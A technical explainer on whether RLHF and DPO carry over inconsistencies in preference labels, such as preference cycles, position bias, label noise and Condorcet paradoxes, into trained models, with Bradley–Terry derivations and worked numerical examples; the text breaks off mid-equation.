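# Whether RLHF and DPO inherit inconsistency from the preference labels they learn from

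## How comparison labels train a model, and what counts as inconsistency

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) train a language model on judgments about its answers. Developers apply them after the model has learned to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents and, usually, after showing it examples of good answers. Both methods start from comparison labels, each of which records that a person, or another language model acting as a judge, found one of two answers to the same prompt better. Developers use these labels for qualities that have no answer key, such as the tone of a reply or the merit of a poem. They also use them because judging an answer is far easier than writing one, as Lambert notes in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*.

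*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) brought the approach to language models, with experiments that included summarization. OpenAI used it in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. DPO followed in 2023 as a simpler alternative and remains in use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate DPO datasets for two models released that year.

Comparison labels can contradict each other. They may rank answer A above B, B above C, and C above A, forming a cycle. A judge may also pick a different winner when the same two answers are shown in the opposite order. In their standard forms, RLHF and DPO assume that the labels reflect a single score for each answer, but no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. Researchers disagree about whether the contradictions reach the trained model, disappear during training, or turn into some other fault.

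### Where the labels come from

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a typical label from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The person preferred the longer answer. The label records the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not whether the person chose based on the correct name or the added caution.

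To collect labels for InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time. The researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine answers gave 36 labels. Labels from one ranking cannot form a cycle, even if the same contractor would have produced one by judging each pair separately, so contradictions can arise only between rankings. Other developers ask for a graded verdict, for example on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the grade to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

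An AI judge's label can come from its output probabilities. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave Google's PaLM 2 a set of instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and asked which answer was better. They took the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next output and rescaled them to sum to one, which gives a label such as 0.6 to 0.4. Because the order of the answers affected the result, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports a stricter rule, under which the judge labelled 382 pairs twice and only the 307 pairs that got the same label both times became DPO data.

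Some preference labels are derived from scores instead of direct comparisons. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 preference pairs for a small language model. For writing tasks, the developers scored sampled answers with their own reward model and built pairs from the scores, while people annotated the instruction-following pairs. Pairs built from scores contain no cycles because the scores rank the answers. Any contradictions in the reward model's own training labels had already gone through one round of fitting when that model was trained.

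Labelers' preferences can also contain cycles that don't appear in the dataset. A cycle among three answers shows up only if all three pairs are labeled. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) describe the common practice as generating a few answers per prompt and labeling the resulting pairs. With only two answers per prompt, the data contain no cycles, even if every labeler's preferences are cyclic.

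### What an ordinal label leaves out

A comparison label is ordinal, meaning that it records which response is preferred but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the problem with two models and three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the other has slightly better spelling and style on the remaining two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the developer might value the medical correction at 100 units and each improvement in spelling and style at 0.2. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that uses only ordinal labels can pick the most preferred model in every case. Their proof assumes a single developer with complete and transitive preferences, so the problem arises even when no label contradicts another.

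Whitfill and Slocum identify two problems with inferring how much better one answer is than another from how often people choose it. The inference assumes that people choose a much better answer more reliably than a slightly better one, but nearly everyone will reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone will reject dangerous medical advice, even though the stakes are different. Real datasets also typically contain only one comparison of any two answers, which is not enough to estimate a frequency.

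As an alternative, five labelers stated how much they would pay for each improvement, giving over 25,000 amounts. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on ordinal labels. Some advantage was expected because the model was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, but a gap this large is evidence against the idea that ordinal labels already capture how strong a preference is.

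### From labels to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects labels with scores. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The gap between A and B is 1, so the model predicts that A beats B with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. B beats C with the same probability. The gap between A and C is 2, so A beats C with probability of about 0.88. Adding ten points to all three scores would not change these probabilities, so pairwise data identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues note.

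*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the logistic formula from a simple account of choice, in which a random disturbance shifts the perceived score of each answer on each occasion and the person picks the answer with the higher shifted score. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula. An occasional choice of C over A is therefore compatible with the model.

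A model that gives each response a single score cannot represent a stable cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If A beats B more than half the time, A's score must be higher than B's. If B also beats C more than half the time, A's score must be higher than C's, so A must beat C more than half the time too. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list this transitivity among the model's key assumptions and add that people violate it in practice.

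In RLHF a reward model supplies the scores. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, and it reads one answer at a time. Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the winner of a comparison, $y_l$ the loser, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset. A label that agrees with a score gap of 1 costs 0.31, and a label that contradicts the same gap costs 1.31. Training shifts the scores until the total cost is as low as the model can make it.

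How accurate a reward model's scores must be depends on how they are used. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, so changing the scores does no harm if the order stays the same. That holds for picking the best of several candidates, but the next stage of RLHF also uses the size of the gaps between scores.

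### From scores to a policy

In this stage the language model takes the role of a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Without a penalty the policy tends to drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates, and Ouyang and colleagues added theirs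 to limit exactly this.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective leads to a loss with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Combining the two terms for one prompt gives

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

Apart from a constant, this is $-\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

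$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the score yields

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

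The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the remaining expression into the reward-model loss, with the trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi_r$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y_w) - s_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $s_\pi(x,y)$ is short for $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with both probabilities taken for the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$.

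Each training step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the change is largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

DPO uses the quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as an implicit score, so it drops the reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, as Raheja and Pochhi also note. In theory, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy, given enough data and a model flexible enough to represent the optimum. They can produce different policies in practice because RLHF scores new answers from the policy during training, while basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs.

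Small differences in score matter because $\beta$ controls how strongly they affect the policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the *Index SLM Technical Report*, a score gap of 1 multiplies the policy's odds of A over B by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, at the optimum. Spread over an answer of 100 word fragments, that is a change of roughly ten percent in the odds at each one. A gap that corresponds to a 73 percent win rate among labelers can therefore make the policy choose A over B almost every time.

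### Four kinds of inconsistency

Random error is the most familiar kind of inconsistency. Someone with a settled preference can produce a cycle just by misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button. If each pair of the three answers with scores 2, 1 and 0 is labeled once, the labels form a cycle about 13 percent of the time, even if the Bradley–Terry model describes the labeler perfectly. For three equally good answers, this happens 25 percent of the time. These cycles become rarer with repeated labels, because the majority on each pair settles on the better answer.

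Unstable repeated judgments are not always slips, though. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a PRISM participant who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They class this as a non-attitude, a response from someone who has no preference to report. They distinguish it from preferences constructed on the spot, faults of the rating task, and genuine preferences. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, the more consistent annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent ones did. This systematic difference does not fit a model of independent errors around a true score. Both datasets contain ratings of single items, so they show how unstable judgments can be but do not measure cycles directly.

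A single person's preferences can also form a cycle that persists when the comparisons are carefully repeated. Raheja and Pochhi say such cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. A reader might choose A over B because A is more accurate, B over C because B is clearer, and C over A because C is much shorter and A's extra accuracy no longer seems worth the length. If the reader makes the same three choices the next day, collecting more labels won't remove the cycle. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether it is a mistake.

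A group that decides each pair by majority can produce a Condorcet cycle even if every member is consistent. Suppose three labelers rank three answers as follows.

| Labeler | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

A group's preferences can be cyclic even when each member's ranking is consistent. If Ana ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Chloe ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* recounts. A single reader can have the same cyclic preferences if she ranks the answers in these three orders on three criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, and picks whichever answer in a pair wins on more of them.

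People can disagree without their combined preferences being inconsistent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user values and another finds too long, where no single preference is correct. If Ben changed his ranking to match Ana's, the group would still disagree, but its majority votes would give the consistent order A, B, C. Training commonly pools many people's preference labels and fits one scoring function to them all. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the preferences of a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain the pooled labels but may not match any real person's.

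Order effects, called position bias in AI judges, are changes in preference caused by the order in which two answers appear on the screen or in the prompt. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) gives a formal test. Write $P(A,B)$ for the probability that the judge picks A when A comes first. A judge free of position bias satisfies $P(A,B) = 1 - P(B,A)$. A judge that gives 0.7 to whichever answer comes first fails, because $P(A,B)$ and $P(B,A)$ sum to 1.4 instead of 1.

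Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, gives A a probability of 0.5 in this case. This removes the bias, and the resulting label contains no information about which answer is better. If the judge does favour A, the average keeps that preference. For example, if the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A is shown first and 0.6 when it is shown second, the average is 0.75.

An order effect can create a cycle even when the judge has no preference among the answers. A judge that always picks the first answer, and sees the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If the researchers randomize the order within each pair, the same judge's labels look like coin flips, and a quarter of its triples will be cyclic. A count of cycles in a dataset therefore does not show which of the four causes produced them.

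### Writing answers and comparing them

A policy answers a prompt by sampling from a probability distribution. For a given prompt, each possible answer has one probability under the policy and another under the reference policy, and together these give the answer a single implicit score. Because each answer has a single score, ranking answers by score cannot produce a cycle. The policy may produce A today and B tomorrow because it samples at random, which does not involve a circular ordering of the two.

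Comparing responses is a different task from writing them. The user puts A and B into a new prompt and asks which is better, and the model's answer depends on how likely "1" or "2" is to follow that longer text. The DPO derivation doesn't tie this answer to the model's probability of writing A or B, so a policy could be much more likely to write A than B and still pick B when the two appear side by side. The three pairs among A, B and C make three different prompts, or six with both orders, and the answers can form a cycle or change with position.

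The model being trained and the model that judges its answers are often the same network. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues started from a model and used that same model to supply the rewards for its training. It graded answers one at a time, from 1 to 10. If it had been asked to compare answers in pairs instead, it could have contradicted itself.

Standard DPO data contain prompts and answers but no questions about which of two answers is better, so any effect on how the model compares answers is a side effect of training it to write them. A pairwise judge trained directly on comparison labels learns the verdicts, so it can in principle learn a preference cycle or a habit of picking the first answer. Score-based reward models can represent neither, because they score one answer at a time and, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) observes, a scalar score assumes that preferences are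 transitive. Some researchers have therefore proposed preference models that allow cycles.

### Three senses of "inherit"

In the strictest sense, a model inherits inconsistency if it repeats the cycles in its training labels. For example, the labels rank A over B, B over C and C over A, and the trained model gives the same three verdicts. For a single prompt, only a model that compares answers can do this. To test for it, researchers ask the model for verdicts on all three pairs, in both orders, and look for the cycles that were in the labels.

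Reward models, and policies when they generate text, inherit inconsistency in a weaker sense. The cycle becomes an ordinary ranking that has no good basis and that another sample of labels could have reversed. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe supply equal numbers of labels, and the dataset covers the pairs A–B and B–C but not A–C. A beats B two times in three, and B beats C equally often. The Bradley–Terry fit gives each of these pairs a score gap of 0.69, which implies that A beats C with probability 0.8, yet two of the three labelers prefer C to A. If the dataset had covered B–C and C–A instead, the same people would have produced the ranking B, C, A.

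The trained model in this example is transitive, so a test for cycles would not reveal the fault. Researchers would find it only by retraining on a different selection of pairs and comparing the rankings. Theoretical results give reason to expect this sensitivity to the choice of pairs more widely. Gölz and colleagues prove that when users' tastes differ, the loss in average satisfaction under RLHF depends on how the compared pairs are sampled and can grow without limit in the worst case. Han and colleagues derive bounds showing that the choice of pairs affects the quality of a DPO-trained policy even under the method's usual assumptions.

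In the loosest sense, a model inherits inconsistency if inconsistent labels make it worse. Contradictory labels partly cancel, which weakens the training signal. If labelers prefer A to B 90 percent of the time and a fault in the collection then flips a fifth of all labels at random, the observed rate falls to 74 percent and the fitted score gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.0. A still ranks above B, but with closer pairs and few labels, some orders will come out wrong. Researchers can detect this by training one model on the faulty labels and another on cleaned labels, then comparing the quality of their answers. A difference in quality alone does not show whether cycles, order effects or simple mistakes caused it.

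All three senses require that the labels caused the fault. A language model can contradict itself in comparisons before it has seen any preference labels, since Lee and colleagues found position bias in PaLM 2, which had not been trained as a judge. So a cycle in a trained model's verdicts counts as inherited only if it was absent or rarer in the same model before preference training, or in a copy trained on consistent labels.

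## The view that fitting a single score removes cycles

On this view, cycles in the labels cannot carry over to a score-based reward model or the implicit scores of a DPO-trained policy, because neither can represent a cycle. Cyclic labels cancel during fitting, and the rest of the data determines the ranking. The core of the argument is arithmetic, so it holds for any dataset and model size.

### Why scores and log-ratios cannot form a cycle

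Take any three answers and give them any scores. Going from A to B to C and back to A, the score gaps add up to zero:

$$[r(A)-r(B)] + [r(B)-r(C)] + [r(C)-r(A)] = 0.$$

For a model to rank A above B, B above C and C above A, the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A would all have to be positive, but they always sum to zero. A reward model that rates several qualities separately and then adds up the ratings cannot produce a cycle either, because, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* notes, it still ranks answers by one number.

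The Bradley–Terry model imposes a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. It sets the score gap between two answers equal to the log odds of a win, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the win rate. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that scores can reproduce a set of win rates exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop. Suppose A beats B 73 percent of the time, B beats C 73 percent of the time, and A beats C only 60 percent of the time. The majorities give a consistent order, but the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A are about 1, 1 and −0.4, which sum to 1.6. No scores reproduce these rates exactly, so fitting has to change them even though they contain no cycle.

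The same reasoning covers DPO, because its implicit score $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is also a single number for each answer at every step of training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can take this form if we add a term that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. DPO can therefore learn any ranking that a separate reward model can, but it cannot learn a cycle.

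A policy also ranks answers by plain probability. This ranking has no cycles either, but it can disagree with the implicit scores. For the optimal policy,

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a score gap of 1 in favor of A, the last term is 10. If the reference policy made B $e^{15}$ times as likely as A, the trained policy still makes B about 150 times as likely. Over an answer of 100 word fragments, that initial factor requires a difference of only about 16 percent per fragment. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a flaw in DPO in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, though they acknowledge that the optimal RLHF policy also prefers B here. With either method, the order in the labels governs how far each answer moves from its starting probability, so the trained policy can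 still prefer B if the reference policy favored it strongly enough.

### Ranking by share of wins

If labelers compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their share of wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this, assuming unlimited data and a model that can assign any score to any answer. The paper calls the share of wins the Borda count, after a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way.

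Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change to any one score no longer lowers the loss. Setting the derivative for answer $i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that $i$ wins against $j$. The left side adds up the observed win rates of answer $i$, and the right side adds up the win rates that the scores predict. Now suppose A has a higher score than B. The model then predicts that A does better than B against every third answer, and that A wins more than half of their direct comparisons. A's predicted total is therefore higher, and since predicted and observed totals match, A's observed total is higher too.

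The proof requires every pair to be compared the same number of times, and *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns that the result may not hold otherwise.

Even when every pair is compared equally often, the fitted ranking can contradict a majority. In an example from Xing, A beats B 60 percent of the time and C 60 percent of the time, while B beats C 88 percent of the time. A wins both of its matchups, but B has the higher average win rate, 64 percent to A's 60, so the fit ranks B first. Xing derives these rates from a labeler whose attention varies. The labeler easily sees that B is better than C but has trouble seeing that A is better than C, even though the difference between A and C is twice as large as the difference between B and C.

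For weak preferences, Xing shows that the fit approximately splits the log odds into a part that scores can express and a cyclic part that the fit discards. With three equally sampled answers, the cyclic part adds the same amount to the log odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the example, the log odds of A over B are 0.4, and the cyclic part is roughly 0.67 per pair. Subtracting it leaves about −0.27, which puts B ahead. Discarding the cyclic part can therefore reverse a majority preference even when the majorities form no cycle. Xing also found a cyclic part larger than sampling noise in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models.

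### The balanced cycle

The case of Ana, Ben and Chloe shows the cancellation most clearly. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. If the labels cover all three pairs equally, each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other. Each therefore wins half of its comparisons overall, so the fitted scores are equal.

Any attempt to keep part of the cycle makes the overall fit worse. With equal scores, the average loss is 0.69 per label. Scoring A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C would match the observed rates on those two pairs and lower their loss to 0.64. But it would predict that A beats C 80 percent of the time, when A wins only a third of those comparisons. The loss on that pair would rise to 1.15, and the average across all three pairs to 0.81.

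With equal scores, the optimal policy is the reference policy, because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for every answer and drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. DPO gives the same result without computing a score. At the start of training, the labels push the policy toward A and away from B, toward B and away from C, and toward C and away from A, all with equal force. These pushes cancel, so the average update is zero. If the reference policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, those probabilities don't change.

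Xiao and colleagues derive a different distribution for the same cycle, in which each answer has a probability of one third. They assume a policy whose probabilities are proportional to $e^r$, which requires a penalty other than the standard one. Under the standard penalty, the labelers' tie preserves the reference policy's higher probability for A, although no majority supports it.

Exact cancellation also depends on balanced counts. Suppose a developer collects one label for each pair, each from a randomly chosen labeler. The labels form a cycle only a third of the time. The rest of the time they form a strict ranking, and the fit puts one answer first even though the group's preferences are symmetrical. A real model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on other prompts can change its answers to this one.

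### Random flips

Random mistakes differ from a balanced cycle because there is a real preference behind them. Suppose labelers prefer A to B 80 percent of the time, and an error then flips 10 percent of all labels. A now wins in

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

of the labels. The fitted score gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still ranks first. More generally, if errors flip a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, a true rate $p$ becomes

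$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

A 10 percent flip rate shrinks each majority's margin above 50 percent by a fifth. If the rate is the same for all pairs and labelers compare them equally often, every answer's share of wins moves toward one half by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same for any flip rate below one half.

The smaller gap may matter little to the final policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, training on the clean labels multiplies the policy's odds of A over B by about a million, and training on the noisy ones multiplies them by about 35,000. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a reward function has the right order, the optimal RLHF policy improves on the reference policy in true average reward, whatever the size of the gaps. They prove the same for DPO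 when its implicit scores have the right order. The improved policy may still be worse than one trained on exact scores.

Some order effects also amount to random flips. Suppose a judge never errs when the better answer comes first but errs 40 percent of the time when it comes second. If the order is random, training a score-based model on this judge's labels is equivalent to training it on labels flipped at random 20 percent of the time. Nishimori and colleagues prove this equivalence for any model whose output changes sign but not size when the two answers swap places, as a score gap does. Such a model cannot learn the judge's preference for the first position.

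In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) randomly flipped 10 to 30 percent of the labels before training a language model with DPO. They found that quality fell steadily as the share of flipped labels grew.

This decline is consistent with the calculation, which assumes enough labels to measure each win rate accurately. Developers usually have one label per pair, and that label contains little information about whether an error flipped it. Luo and colleagues work out the best possible guess about whether a label was flipped, for someone who knows the true preference rate. If that rate is 80 percent and flipped and correct labels are equally common, the guess is still wrong one time in five. Training therefore has to average out errors across similar answers and prompts, and some answers are still ranked in the wrong order.

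The assumption that all pairs have the same flip rate is also doubtful. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the rate vary between comparisons and rise above one half. For example, when the better answer's advantage is hard to see, labelers may usually choose a more fluent rival. A flip rate of 60 percent would turn a true 80 percent preference for the better answer into 44 percent, and the fit would rank the worse answer first. More labels of the same kind would only make that ranking more certain.

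### *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* and the one-label condition

Anyone who holds the single-score view also has to explain why RLHF works well even though the ranking it learns can go against majorities. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, an answer that wins a majority against every other answer is called the Condorcet winner. Many theorists expect a good voting rule to rank it first, but Borda count sometimes doesn't. In Xing's example, A is the Condorcet winner, but the fit ranks B first.

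Xiao and colleagues argue that the way developers collect labels usually avoids this failure. They assume that each pair of answers to a prompt gets exactly one label. The labels may come from different people and may form cycles. Every observed win rate is then 0 or 1, so an answer's share of wins is the share of other answers it beat. Among five answers, a Condorcet winner has four wins and no other answer has more than three, so it gets the highest score. If the labels contain no cycles, the answers have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and the fitted scores reproduce the whole ranking.

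Cycles turn into ties under this condition. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. A, B and C have two wins each and D has none, so the fit gives A, B and C equal scores and places D below them. The cycle does not disturb the rest of the ranking, but the fit ties A with B even though the only label on that pair favors A.

Xiao and colleagues' result adds something only when labelers judge every pair of answers separately. Sun, Shen and Ton note that preference datasets often contain about half as many comparisons as answers, so each answer appears in only one comparison and no cycles can form. The InstructGPT contractors' rankings did cover every pair within a group of answers, but a ranking contains no cycles either.

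The result also concerns the winner in the collected labels, which may differ from the winner in the population. In Xing's example, 60 percent of judgments favor A over each rival. If independent labelers each judge one pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 36 percent of the time. The fit will recover a Condorcet winner if the labels contain one, but that winner may be B or C.

The Bradley–Terry model has no finite best score for an answer that has won at least once and never lost, because raising that answer's score always lowers the training loss. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) traces the condition for finite scores to work by Ford in 1957. When each pair has one label, a Condorcet winner always has this problem because it never loses. A small penalty on large scores, like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues use, keeps the scores finite and preserves the ranking by number of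 wins.

Reinforcement learning does not always preserve this result. Xiao and colleagues note that the winner remains the policy's most likely answer if $\beta$ is small enough. With a larger $\beta$, an answer that was much more likely under the reference policy can remain more likely than the winner.

Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's good behavior here "largely incidental" because it follows from developers' reluctance to pay for more than one label per pair. If a developer bought several labels per pair and fitted them all in the usual way, the ranking would again follow Borda count. Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote on each pair first and training on the result. In Xing's example, this puts A first. It also treats a 60 percent majority the same as an 88 percent majority, which discards evidence of how strongly the group prefers one option.

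### What the argument does not cover

The argument does not apply to pairwise judges, which can learn cyclic verdicts directly from their labels. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* cites PairRM as a judge of this type. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, so ranking 4 answers takes 6 comparisons and ranking 16 takes 120.

The argument also doesn't cover a policy's verdicts when a user asks it to compare two texts, because each comparison is a new prompt. Some trained judges contradict themselves less than they did before training, but the no-cycle argument cannot explain this, because judges of this form could also have come to contradict themselves more.

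Fitting a single score does not remove systematic error, because that error can be consistent. Suppose A, B and C deserve scores of 2, 1 and 0, but labelers prefer short answers and C is the shortest. If this preference adds 3 to C's score, the labels fit the scores 2, 1 and 3 exactly. Xing points out that a preference for concise answers or familiar formats can fully satisfy the Bradley–Terry model and still reverse the order that careful judgment would give.

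Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. This annotator is wrong every time the GPT-3.5 answer is better, which violates the requirement that the chance of error stay below one half. A reward model trained on these labels can learn to reward the features that distinguish GPT-4's writing, and a test for cycles would not detect this problem in the labels or the model.

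## The view that inconsistency survives in a changed form

Researchers who hold this view accept that scores cannot form a cycle, but they argue that the fit must replace the cycle with something else, and that what replaces it depends on accidents of data collection. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that $n$ answers have $n(n-1)/2$ win rates, but a Bradley–Terry fit has only $n-1$ free scores to reproduce them. Ten answers, for example, have 45 win rates and 9 free scores. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the 9 scores reproduce all 45 rates. If they don't, the fit must get some of the rates wrong.

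### A ranking decided by the missing pair

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) use a group like Ana, Ben and Chloe to show how much RLHF depends on which pairs the dataset contains. If nobody compares A with C, the fitted reward is 0.69 higher for A than for B and 0.69 higher for B than for C, although C beats A two times in three. Leaving out a different pair produces a different winner from the same three people.

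| Pair nobody labeled | Fitted ranking | Prediction for that pair | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C | A, B, C | A beats C 80% of the time | 33% |
| A–B | B, C, A | B beats A 80% of the time | 33% |
| B–C | C, A, B | C beats B 80% of the time | 33% |

The training loss does not reveal the error, because the scores match every rate in the data. New labels on the same two pairs would also match the scores, so only comparisons of A with C would expose it.

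Policy training then enlarges it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by about 1,000 and the odds of A over C by about a million. If the labels had covered all three pairs equally, training would have left the policy unchanged.

An arbitrary winner does little harm on average in this group, since each answer is one person's favorite, one person's second choice and one person's last. The harm falls on Ben, because the model now almost always writes the answer he likes least. The damage is larger when the group is unevenly split. Suppose 20 percent of labelers share Ana's ranking, 45 percent share Ben's and 35 percent share Chloe's. The majorities still form a cycle, with A beating B 55 percent of the time, B beating C 65 percent and C beating A 80 percent. A has the lowest share of wins by a wide margin. Yet if nobody compares A with C, the fit ranks A first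 and predicts that it beats C 69 percent of the time.

A pair may also be rare rather than missing. Developers often draw both answers in a comparison from the model itself, so labelers rarely compare two answers that the model rarely writes. Suppose the reference policy writes B 60 percent of the time and A and C 20 percent each, and Ana, Ben and Chloe again supply equal numbers of labels. The pair A–C then comes up a third as often as A–B or B–C. The fitted reward for A is 0.27 higher than for B and 0.54 higher than for C, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy writes A 83 percent of the time. The labelers have no collective favorite, but A comes out ahead because the reference policy rarely produces the pair A–C, in which most labels favor C.

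### The cycle test and what the fit throws away

Developers can test whether any scores fit a set of win rates by checking Xing's condition, that the log odds sum to zero around every loop. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 2.08 (about 0.69 for each of the three steps), so no scores fit.

Without labels on A–C, there is no loop to add up, so any rates for the other two pairs pass the consistency test. If chains of comparisons connect all the answers, the number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs minus the number of answers, plus one. With two answers per prompt, that number is zero, so the dataset always passes.

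When the test fails, training still produces scores. Xing shows that for weak preferences they are approximately the ones that minimize

$$\sum_{i,j} \rho_{ij}\,\big[\ell_{ij} - (r_i - r_j)\big]^2,$$

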